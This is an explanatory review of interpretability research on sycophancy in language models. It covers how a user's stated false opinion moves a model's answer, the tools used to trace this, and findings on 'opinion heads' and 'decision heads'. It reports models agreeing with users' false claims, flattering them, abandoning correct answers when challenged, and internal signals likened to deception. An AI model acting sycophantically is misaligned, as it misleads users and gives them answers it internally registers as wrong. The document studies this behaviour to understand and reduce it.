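# Sycophancy and truthfulness inside language models: are they represented separately?

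## The question, and how researchers look inside a model

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user or flatter them, even when this makes its answers less accurate. For example, a model answers Canberra when a user asks only for the capital of Australia. If the user adds that they believe it is Sydney, the same model may agree, even though the user has given no evidence.

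Researchers call this sycophantic agreement, meaning that a model endorses a user's false claim even though it correctly answers the neutral prompt, which is the same question without any user opinion. In genuine agreement, the model endorses a true claim. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, which can accompany right and wrong answers alike. Models also defer to users on questions with no agreed answer, such as political ones. This is usually called opinion sycophancy, to distinguish it from factual sycophancy, as in the Sydney example.

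### Two accounts of one wrong answer

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, uses the Sydney case to set out two accounts of what happens inside the model. Under "blind agreement", training has made the model go along with users, and nothing inside it distinguishes a user who is wrong from one who is right. Under "registered-but-overridden", the account Pandey argues for, the components that respond to any false statement also respond to the user's, but later components produce agreement anyway.

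The two accounts make different predictions. If the model agrees without registering the user's error, a classifier that uses the model's internal state to tell true statements from false ones should fail on the false claims the model agrees with. Disabling the components that respond to falsehood should also not change how often the model agrees. If the model does register the error, the classifier should succeed, and disabling those components should make the model agree more often, because they were limiting its agreement. Blocking the user's opinion from influencing the answer would not distinguish the accounts. It may well restore the answer Canberra, but both accounts allow for that, since the model answers Canberra whenever no opinion is present.

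The remedies differ as well. A model that does not detect the error would have to learn to do so, which means changing how it represents truth. If a model detects the error but agrees anyway, weakening whatever overrides that information might be enough.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a reading that differs from both. They argue that a useful model revises its answers when the prompt contains new information, and that sycophancy is the same process giving too much weight to an unsupported opinion. They added a false claim to questions that four commercial models had answered correctly, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, far more often than they followed the user, though an unsupported claim carried more weight from the user than from a neutral third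 party. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer changed little, which counts somewhat against the idea that they agree in order to please. On this reading, a model could still register the error, but it would be overridden by the general ability to update on new information, which is worth keeping.

### Sycophancy measured from the outside

Researchers knew about sycophancy well before they looked for its mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four kinds of task. The assistants gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it, and they dropped correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?". They also shifted their answers toward a user's guess, and they repeated the user's mistake when the user attributed a famous poem to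 the wrong poet. A wrong guess lowered accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user said they were really not sure.

All five assistants had learned from human preferences. In this stage of post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), people choose between pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the kind they choose. To see whether this stage rewards sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 such pairs by 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6%. Optimising responses against a model of these preferences increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

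Many later papers repeated the explanation more strongly than that evidence allowed, and two studies have since weakened the case for it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training. Most of it was already there after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. Preference training raised it in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human choices themselves. In three datasets, people favoured the more agreeable response by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, but the margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Human preference probably contributes to sycophancy but no longer looks like its main source.

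Current models still vary widely in how often they adopt a user's suggested answer. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. These rates include more than sycophancy, because in half of the questions the model had started out wrong and the user's suggestion was correct. Small changes in the test can also affect the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one benchmark, cites earlier work in which phrasing the user's input as a question instead of an assertion changed measured sycophancy substantially. No such rate can decide between the two accounts, because a model that doesn't register the user's error and one that registers it but agrees anyway would write the same sentence about Sydney.

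### What it means for a model to "know" the answer

Before calling the Sydney answer sycophantic, a researcher has to show that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) points out that a model can agree with a false claim out of ignorance rather than deference. Most studies therefore filter their questions first, ideally keeping those the model answers correctly on the neutral prompt and still answers correctly when the question is reworded.

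In practice the filters test stability in other ways. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use a neutral prompt and require the correct answer to beat the runner-up by at least 1.0 in log-probability (about 2.7 times as likely) and at least 80% of 50 randomly sampled answers to be correct. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, use multiple-choice questions. They swap the letters attached to the right answer and a wrong one, then swap the texts, and keep a question only if the model follows the right answer through every swap. A model that still chooses D after the right answer has moved to B is tracking position rather than fact. Neither filter rewords the question, so a question could pass even if the model would get a paraphrase of it wrong.

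Strict filtering can leave little sycophancy to study. On the simple sums and facts that passed Vennemeyer and colleagues' filter, one model almost never gave way to the user until the researchers intervened. On a harder, unfiltered set of questions, the same model agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs, but in an unknown share of those it simply didn't know the answer.

Saying that a model "knows" an answer therefore means only that it gives that answer reliably. Vennemeyer and colleagues state that they do not intend a philosophical definition, and Pandey uses "lying" only for an internal signal that separates true assertions from false ones, with no claim about intent. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, would also drop the word "sycophancy". They argue that a sycophant acts for advantage and a model has no interests to advance, so "complacent"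 describes it better. Their objection to the word is reasonable, but it makes little difference to the experiments, because the indicators they suggest, such as how often a model accepts a false premise, are close to what sycophancy researchers already measure.

Truth, the model's own answer and honesty are three different things. Whether a statement is true is a fact about the world. The model's own answer is the one it gives to the neutral prompt, and it can be wrong. These studies can measure honesty only as a match between the model's own answer and the answer it gives the user.

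| Answer to the neutral prompt | User's claim | Reply to the user | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | Sycophantic agreement |
| Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Genuine agreement |
| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Correct disagreement |
| Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | A shared mistake: false, but honest |

Keeping only questions whose answers the model knows removes the shared mistakes. But on the remaining questions, the truth and the model's own answer always coincide, so an internal signal that tracks one also tracks the other, and researchers can't tell from these questions which of the two the model represents.

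### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model used often in this research. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

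Within each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one, so the word "Sydney" in a user's message can affect an answer that begins several words later. A second component then processes each token's vector separately. At the last token, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Because layers add vectors together, a property such as "this statement is false" can be a direction in the space of activations. Most of the tools below look for such directions or interfere with them.

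### Tools for reading a model and tools for changing it

The logit lens treats a middle layer as though it were the last. It converts the residual stream at, say, layer 18 directly into scores for the next token, which show whether Canberra or Sydney leads at that depth. It works well for finding the layer where one answer overtakes the other, but it cannot detect anything that does not yet point to an output word. Using another method, Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion had begun to influence the answer several layers before the lens showed any answer pulling ahead.

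A probe is a simple classifier. Researchers collect activations from many true and many false statements, fit the classifier to the labels, and test it on statements it has not seen. They often report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a probe reads "false" from a model that is about to agree with the claim about Sydney. Later layers may respond to that signal and outweigh it, or they may not respond to it at all, and the AUROC would be the same. A probe can therefore rule out the strict form of blind agreement, in which the activations do not distinguish true from false, but it does not show that the model overrode a "false" signal. A probe can also pick up an accidental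 pattern in the data, for instance if the false statements happen to contain more obscure city names.

A difference-in-means direction requires no fitting. Researchers average the activations over examples that show a behaviour, average them over examples that do not, and subtract:

w = mean of h (behaviour present) − mean of h (behaviour absent)

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. The dot product h · w scores any new example, so the direction can also serve as a probe. If the contrast is between true and false statements, w is a truth direction. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when the directions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

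The contrast used to derive such a direction determines what it captures, and papers that use the same label do not always use the same contrast. Pandey derives a "sycophancy direction" by comparing prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right. Vennemeyer and colleagues compare replies in which the model has falsely agreed with replies in which it has not. A contrast between wrong and right users will pick up the falsity of the claim however the model replies, and Chen and colleagues make roughly this objection to Pandey's results. Some of the disagreement in this literature may result from these different contrasts.

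Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs: h′ = h + αw. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. If the output changes, the direction has a causal effect, which a probe cannot establish. But the model may not rely on that direction without steering, and the behaviour may not be a single thing. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from labels that lump agreement with praise can shift both, even if the model handles them separately.

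Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. A researcher might run the neutral prompt, save the residual stream at layer 14, and insert it at layer 14 while the model processes the Sydney prompt. If the answer swings back to Canberra, that location carries the difference between the two runs. Chen and colleagues put a number on the swing. With Δ as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the user's answer,

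recovery = (Δ patched − Δ with opinion) ÷ (Δ neutral − Δ with opinion)

A recovery of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. The result shows where an effect occurs but not what information produces it, because a patch carries over everything that differs between the two prompts at that spot. Choosing prompts that differ in only one respect is therefore important.

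Ablation means removing part of a model's computation and measuring what changes. Researchers may set an attention head's output to zero or to its average, or subtract a direction from the residual stream. If sycophancy falls, the removed part was contributing to it, provided that removing random parts of similar size does not have the same effect. A null result is weaker evidence, since large models often have other components that can do the same job. Pandey found that replacing the outputs of a set of heads with their averages had a clear effect in a model with 7 billion parameters but not in one with 70 billion, although other interventions on the same heads still worked in the larger model.

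All of these tools require access to a model's activations or weights. Outside researchers have that access only for open-weight models, so almost everything known about the mechanism comes from models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest commercial systems.

### Four checks on a selective change

Several studies have reduced sycophancy by altering a small part of a model. A lower sycophancy rate does not show that the alteration changed only the pathway that overrides the correct answer, which is a much stronger claim. If that claim is true, four other things should stay the same.

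Accuracy on neutral prompts is the most obvious check, and the one that papers report most often. If it falls, the change has damaged the model's knowledge as well as reducing its deference. A treatment can also turn false agreement into uncertainty, which lowers the sycophancy score without preserving the right answer. This failure is easier to miss. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) lets its models answer "uncertain" and counts moves from correct to uncertain separately from moves from correct to incorrect.

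A model should also still agree with true claims. One that contradicted every user would have a sycophancy rate of zero and would be useless. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore grade each reply against the validity of the user's claim, and count a strong challenge to a valid claim as a separate fault.

Truth should remain readable from the activations. The right test is to fit a probe before the change and apply it unaltered afterwards. If the probe still separates true statements from false ones, the representation it reads has stayed in place. If it fails but a freshly fitted probe succeeds, the information has moved rather than vanished, and the change has affected more than the override. A model could pass the two behavioural checks above and fail this one, so experiments that record only outputs cannot show whether the representation of truth has to change.

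The last requirement is that the model still changes its answer when given good evidence. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) count a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift makes the reply epistemically worse. Under this definition, properly updating on new evidence is not sycophancy.

Few studies test for this, and the results of Shapira and colleagues suggest that many treatments would fail. Opus 5, which resisted users well, adopted a credible source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts and steering that made a model less sycophantic also made it less responsive to reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated. In two open models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights chosen only for their part in sycophancy, and the models also became somewhat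 less responsive to corrections from experts and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using reliable sources and no user opinion, they found about a third of the same weights, whereas repeating the original selection on fresh examples recovered 70 to 85%. This partial overlap leaves room for a treatment that removes deference to users while keeping the model responsive to reliable sources, but none of the treatments they tried did so.

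## How a user's stated opinion changes the answer on its way through the network

Multiple-choice questions work well for tracing a user's opinion through a model, because the answer is a single letter and researchers can compare the scores of all the letters at any layer. Suppose a model correctly answers a chemistry question with D, helium. The user then adds that they believe the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model answers B. Three research groups have followed cases like this from the prompt to the answer, and their findings are more consistent for the later layers than for the earlier ones.

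### The layer at which the preferred answer flips

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested seven models of similar size on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 academic subjects. Each prompt opened with the user stating a belief in a randomly chosen wrong answer. The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates somewhat overstate sycophancy because they include questions the models would have got wrong anyway.

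They then applied the logit lens to two of the seven models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer they converted the four letters' logits into a score between 0 and 1:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest of the four) ÷ (highest of the four − lowest of the four)

In Llama, neither the correct letter nor the user's letter had a clear advantage in the first ten layers. The two prompts diverged between layers 16 and 19. The correct letter took the lead under the neutral prompt, while adding the opinion made the user's letter dominant at about layer 19. In Qwen the change came at about layer 22. The correct letter never gained a strong lead when the prompt contained the opinion. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the opinion stopping the factual preference from forming. The lens can't establish that, because the model could still hold information about the correct answer in a form that doesn't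 yet favor a letter.

Wang and colleagues tested for a causal effect by using activation patching in both directions. They patched the layer where the two prompts' output distributions differed most, reported as layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Inserting the neutral prompt's activation into the opinion run reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. Inserting the opinion run's activation into the neutral run raised agreement with the wrong answer to 47%, although the neutral prompt contained no opinion. The effect is therefore reversible, but the experiment gives little evidence about where it arises. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so a swap at layer 32 replaces an almost finished answer and would work under nearly any account of the earlier steps. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues put Llama's peak difference near layer 23, which makes their second, deeper stage hard to place.

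All seven models agreed more often with a first-person opinion ("I believe") than with a third-person one ("they believe"), by 13.6% on average. Both versions described the speaker's expertise, and the gap varied with that description. Llama followed a self-described beginner 48.7% of the time and a beginner described in the third person 23.9% of the time. For advanced speakers, the figures were 45.8% and 35.3%. Inside Llama, the two wordings produced similar output distributions until about layer 24, after which the first-person distribution moved further from the neutral prompt's. Wang and colleagues also report that a user's claimed expertise has almost no effect, a finding that other researchers dispute.

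### Three runs that separate the opinion from the answer

The lens shows when an answer becomes the model's top prediction, but information about the user's opinion may have reached the end of the prompt earlier. Chen and colleagues designed their experiment to test this. Their "plain" run contains a question and four options, and their "deceptive" run adds a user opinion that names a wrong option. Both prompts end with the opening of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token has to be the letter of an option.

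The model answers D in one of these runs and B in the other, so any component that helps write the final letter will differ between them, whether or not it has anything to do with the opinion. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third run, label-swapped, which contains no opinion. It reuses the letter swap from their question filter, so helium is now B, and a model that understands the options answers B.

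The answer changes from D to B in both altered runs, but for different reasons. A component that writes the chosen letter should matter in both runs, while one that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the deceptive run.

For each altered run, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from the plain run, one layer at a time. They measured recovery, the share of the opinion's effect on Δ that the patch undoes, where Δ is the logit of the plain run's letter (D) minus that of the altered run's letter (B). If Δ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the deceptive run and 1 after a patch at layer 14, recovery is (1 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2), or 0.5.

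In Llama-3.1-8B, patches into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. The logit lens showed the same boundary. All four letters stayed near the chance level of 0.25 through layer 16, and then one rose sharply. Chen and colleagues call this step answer retrieval. Patches into the deceptive run began to have an effect much earlier, at around layer 12. So for about five layers, the last token already holds information that will lead to the wrong answer, while the lens shows no preference for any letter. The researchers call this earlier step opinion registration.

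The boundary depends little on how it is drawn. Before layer 17, no question reached 50% recovery in the label-swapped comparison. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same order of events, with retrieval starting after layer 17 in Mistral and after layer 27 in Gemma, which has more layers.

### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens, so some of them must bring the opinion to the last token. Chen and colleagues looked for them by patching one head's output at a time. From layer 17 onward, largely the same heads mattered in the deceptive and label-swapped runs, and their effect sizes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.85. These answer retrieval heads do the same job whether or not the user has stated an opinion. Among the earlier heads, the correlation was only 0.26, because several had a clear effect in the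 deceptive run but little in the label-swapped run. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads.

Probes on the heads' outputs supported this division. A probe on the answer retrieval heads could decode the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run, so these heads carry whichever answer the model is about to give. A probe on the opinion heads could decode the user's answer in the deceptive run but could not decode the correct answer well in either run.

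A probe could recover "B" from an opinion head's output whether the head has written the answer itself or a pointer that means something like "the option the user named". To distinguish these, Chen and colleagues used TriviaQA, whose questions have no answer options. They took a head's output from one question, where the user had stated a false answer, and inserted it while the model processed an unrelated question with a different false answer. If the output contains the answer itself, it should make the first question's false answer more likely on the second question. Answer retrieval heads had a strong effect of this kind, while opinion heads had about one-fifth of that effect. This suggests that opinion heads mostly write a pointer, which later layers resolve using the original prompt. A pointer would also explain why the logit lens doesn't detect the opinion between layers 12 and 16.

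The strongest opinion heads do not appear to be induction heads, a general copying mechanism found in many models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Seven heads in Llama-3.1-8B met both standard criteria for an induction head, and none of the ten strongest opinion heads was among them.

Chen and colleagues then changed the opinion heads' outputs in two ways. The first, patching, replaces a head's output with its output from the plain run, which removes only the part that depends on the opinion. They patched heads on questions where the model always adopted the user's opinion, so sycophancy started at 100%. In Llama, patching four heads reduced it to 13.5%, and patching more made little difference. The second, ablation, sets a head's output to zero, which also removes anything else the head does. Ablating a single head in Llama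 raised accuracy in the deceptive run by as much as 44% and lowered accuracy in the plain run by at most 6%. Ablating a small set of heads together removed most of the sycophantic agreement and lowered plain accuracy only slightly.

The opinion signal was less concentrated in the other two models, where each head had a smaller effect and the researchers had to patch more of them.

| Model | Sycophancy after patching opinion heads (from 100%) | Most that ablating one head raised accuracy with the opinion | Most that it lowered accuracy without the opinion |
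|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% with 4 heads | 44% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% with 10 heads | 16.0% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% with 10 heads, 13.1% with 20 | 17.8% | 5.3% |

The small loss of plain accuracy is encouraging, but it is partly due to the method. For the cumulative test, Chen and colleagues ranked heads by the sum of their accuracy in the two runs, so the heads whose removal did the least harm came first. Because their deceptive prompts always named a wrong answer, the results don't show whether a model without its opinion heads could still benefit when the user is right.

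### Other ways of stating an opinion, and "Are you sure?"

To test whether the opinion heads respond to more than the letter B in multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with three other kinds of prompt. In the first, Llama answered TriviaQA questions in its own words and the user proposed a plausible wrong answer. In the second, Llama answered correctly, and in the next turn the user rejected that answer and proposed another. In the third, the user described the wrong option without using any of its words, for example by referring to hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars".

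In each case, 8 of the 10 strongest early heads were the same as in the original test. The heads' effects in the original test correlated with their effects in the new tests at 0.85 for TriviaQA, 0.73 for the two-turn conversation and 0.86 for the descriptions. The result for the descriptions is the most informative, because a head that matched words in the opinion to words in the options would have failed that test. In Mistral and Gemma, too, the same heads carried the opinion across formats.

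The pattern did not hold when the user questioned a correct reply without proposing an answer, writing, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only 4 of the 10 strongest heads matched those for a stated opinion, and the correlation fell to 0.27. This makes sense if opinion heads point to the user's preferred option, because the user did not name one.

Some of the heads involved in this response had the opposite effect when the user did name an answer. Probes could read the original correct answer from several of them after the challenge, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it, which lets the model choose another option. That inference is reasonable because the heads contribute to the switch and carry the correct answer, but directly measuring how much each head lowers the correct answer's score would make the case stronger. Mistral also used a largely separate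 set of heads for bare doubt. Gemma gave way on only 0.8% of the questions, and the 12 usable examples were too few to analyse.

Two other studies examine the same kind of challenge. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found that the heads that most influence these reversals attend disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, prevented a band of six layers from attending to the challenge and the fixed assistant reply that followed it. Llama-3.1-8B then withdrew none of its correct answers, down from 37%, while blocking random bands of six layers changed nothing. They also restored a set of heads they had found using stated opinions and similar hints. This reversed 75% of the withdrawals in the small model Gemma-2-2b but only 44% in Llama, which fits Chen and colleagues'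 finding that bare doubt acts partly through other heads.

An "Are you sure?" test that reads the answer immediately may also mislead about the challenge's effect. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) let models write a reply before giving a final letter. With 96 tokens for the reply, the challenge left accuracy unchanged or lower in three Qwen settings, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. With 1,024 tokens, the same challenge raised accuracy by 3.8 to 5.7 points. A model must drop its first answer to correct a mistake, but dropping it is a failure when nothing better replaces it. The heads that Chen and colleagues found may be involved in both cases.

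### Persuasion changes where a few heads attend

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a user argues for a wrong answer. They used 489 factual questions with four options each, and nine short arguments for one wrong answer to each question. Each argument appealed to logic, credibility or emotion. In a neutral version of each question, the user said they had no preferred answer. The researchers instructed the models to put factual accuracy ahead of agreeing with the user. Even so, the four models switched to the promoted answer in 30% to 55% of cases where they had answered the neutral version correctly.

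Sun and colleagues looked for the components responsible by restoring each head's neutral output at the last token and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In Llama-3-8B, restoring the 24th head in layer 17 raised the probability by 47.3 percentage points on average, against 12.0 for the next most effective head. They call such heads decision heads and found one or two in each model. Restoring the components that process each token separately had much less effect.

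A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it can attend to:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The attention weight aⱼ determines how much the head takes from token j, and the value vⱼ is what that token supplies. Persuasion could change the output by shifting the weights toward a different option or by altering the information stored at the options. Patching the whole output reverses both changes at once, so Sun and colleagues copied only the weights from the neutral run and kept the values from the persuaded run.

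| Model and decision head | Whole output restored | Only attention weights restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 17 head 24 | 47.3 points | 42.1 points |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 29 head 11 | 65.7 points | 56.9 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, layer 18 head 19 | 36.4 points | 27.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 head 31 | 36.1 points | 28.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 24 head 29 | 28.4 points | 19.9 points |

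The weights alone account for 70% to 89% of each head's effect. When the user's opinion changes the answer, a decision head thus performs nearly the same operation as before, but on the wrong option.

That operation turned out to be copying. The text of each option already carries a code identifying that option, and the head copies the code to the last token. When Sun and colleagues plotted the outputs of Llama's decision head in three dimensions, the four options formed the corners of a triangular pyramid. The output moved from the correct corner to the promoted one when persuasion succeeded, and otherwise stayed where it was. If the arguments had gradually reduced the model's confidence, many outputs would have fallen between the corners.

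They next looked for what redirects the attention and found, in each decision head, a single direction in the representations of the options that largely determines which option receives the most attention. When they removed the existing signal along this direction and added a strong one to an option of their choice, the models selected that option between 56% and 90% of the time. Doing the same with random directions left the rate at about 25%, the level expected by chance.

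The signal comes from heads in earlier layers. To locate them, Sun and colleagues replaced the promoted answer's name in the argument with a vague phrase, so that "Christopher Columbus was a skilled navigator" became "A person was a skilled navigator". They then exchanged activations between the two versions at the tokens of the answer options. The exchange usually had its largest effects several layers before the decision head. When they held the decision head's attention fixed during the exchange, the answer changed much less, so the earlier heads appear to work largely by redirecting that head's attention.

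This first link is less well established than the last one. Exchanging eight selected early heads moved the probability of the correct answer by 12% to 72% of the difference between the two versions, depending on the model and the direction of the exchange. When the arguments referred to the promoted answer indirectly, for instance as "the Father of History" instead of Herodotus, they still worked, but 13 to 27 percentage points less often, and the same decision heads had the largest effects.

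### Where the accounts agree and where they differ

The findings about the later layers agree well. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues saw the two answers separate between layers 16 and 19, and Chen and colleagues found that answer retrieval starts at layer 17. Sun and colleagues found their main decision head in layer 17 of the closely related Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues regard their answer retrieval heads as the same kind of component as Sun and colleagues' decision heads, and Gupta and colleagues' strongest heads in Llama and OLMo have the same positions as those decision heads.

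Gupta and colleagues also tested four kinds of misleading hint: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, restoring eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting errors across all four kinds, while restoring random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The last three kinds of hint don't involve agreeing with a user's opinion, so these heads can't serve only to please the user.

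The earlier part of the path is less settled. Chen and colleagues find the opinion at the last token from about layer 12, while Sun and colleagues find the persuasive signal on the answer options, where the decision heads read it. Both could be right, because a head's attention depends on the query at one token and the keys at the tokens it attends to. The signal at the last token could change the query, and the signal on the options could change which option's key matches it.

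The route a model uses may depend on the order of the text, because a token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues put the argument before the answer options, so the options could absorb its influence. In Chen and colleagues' two-turn test, the user stated the opinion after the options, so it could not influence them and had to reach the last token by another path. A simple test of this explanation would be to compare the two orders directly, using the same opinion and the same model, but no one has yet done so.

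In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël attributes sycophancy in ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to a small part of a single weight matrix in the component that processes each token separately. This is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' finding that restoring such components had little effect compared with restoring attention heads. The two findings might be compatible if the matrix acts on an opinion that attention heads have already delivered, but the matrix and the attention heads cannot both be the main bottleneck in the same kind of case.

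The test format also limits what these results establish. Chen and colleagues found that their opinion heads also influenced short free-form answers, but they measured the effect on the first token. Gupta and colleagues found that their set of heads contributed only modestly to sycophancy in free-form answers. Sun and colleagues tested only multiple choice. A pathway for selecting among listed options may therefore explain much of the sycophancy seen in benchmarks but less of it in ordinary conversation.

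Most of these heads already play the same role before post-training. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its pretrained base model and found that the two shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer retrieval heads. Post-training left the retrieval heads' average effect almost unchanged, at 0.118 compared with 0.117, but more than doubled the strongest opinion heads' average effect, from 0.051 to 0.116. When Gupta and colleagues copied a pretrained model's weights for the relevant heads into its post-trained version, the model gave in to users about as often as before. The increase may therefore come from changes to the information that reaches these heads rather than to the heads themselves.

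The opinion heads look like a better target for a selective change than the decision heads, which also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues tested this with questions that the model could answer only with an informative passage. They copied the output of a single decision head from the run with the passage into the run without it. This alone produced the answer supported by the evidence in 45% of cases in Llama, 47% in Gemma and 40% in OLMo, but in no more than 6% in Qwen. Disabling such a head would interfere with the model's ordinary use of what it reads as well as with sycophancy.

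Intervening earlier also has a drawback if the model treats correct and incorrect opinions alike. In Gemma-2-2b, Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to the user's suggestion to a tenth of normal. This removed 75% of the errors that wrong suggestions had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct suggestions had added. Without that change, the model often followed a suggestion even when the user disowned it. When the user said "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong" before naming an option, the model chose that option 71% of the time, compared with 14% when the user made no suggestion.

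## Whether the correct answer survives in a model that has given way

When a user's opinion moves a model's answer from helium to hydrogen, the model's weights do not change, and it will answer the next neutral prompt correctly. Researchers disagree about whether the activations in that run still hold the answer "helium" when the model replies "hydrogen".

Suppression means that the correct answer is still represented in the model, but a stronger signal for the user's answer keeps it out of the reply. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) proposes this for models that reason in writing, and suggests that suppression leaves its own trace in the activations. A monitor could read a suppressed answer from the activations, and weakening the stronger signal might bring it back. Erasure means that the user's answer has overwritten the correct one, so any intervention to save it would have to come before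 that happened.

### Models that were right inside and wrong in their output

A model can favour a better answer halfway through its layers than the one it finally gives. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed this in *Overthinking the Truth*, using false examples rather than false opinions. They asked models to classify a text after up to 40 worked examples, whose labels were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, for example with every positive review labelled "negative". They then used the logit lens to read which label the models favoured at each layer.

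In all 11 models, accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the prompt contained correct or false examples, and then diverged sharply. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), this usually happened between layers 13 and 14. Skipping everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy after false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy after correct examples only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Removing just the attention heads in those late layers worked almost as well. Some of these heads attended to the false labels and copied them. Removing five such heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples across 14 datasets.

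The true label was often ahead for part of the computation, in a form that the model's own output step could decode. Halawi and colleagues consider this more meaningful than a successful probe, since a probe can also find information that the model never uses. Sycophancy does not seem to follow this pattern. When Wang and colleagues applied the lens to Llama, the correct letter never gained a strong lead once the user had stated an opinion, so stopping the computation early would not have recovered it.

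In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied cases where a probe and the model's output disagree. Using questions from three datasets, they compared answers from the output probabilities of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with answers from a linear probe on each model's final layer. The probe was always more accurate, by less than a point for GPT-J on one dataset and by more than 20 points on another. Other researchers had compared such gaps to deception because they thought the model knew a statement was untrue and asserted it anyway.

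To test that reading, Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output each were. They used "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and did not claim that the model intended to deceive. Only one dataset had many such cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. More often, the output was confidently wrong while the probe was uncertain, or the two did well on different questions. Combining them did better than the probe alone in four of six tests, which is hard to explain if the probe reads what the model really believes and the output only distorts it.

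These models had no user to agree with, but the same caution applies to sycophancy. When a probe's output differs from a sycophantic answer, this suggests hidden knowledge only if the probe is confident and the model answers the neutral prompt reliably. Liu and colleagues also warn that a model may still be using a feature that a probe fails to find, which matters even more for claims that the correct answer has been erased.

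### The case for erasure

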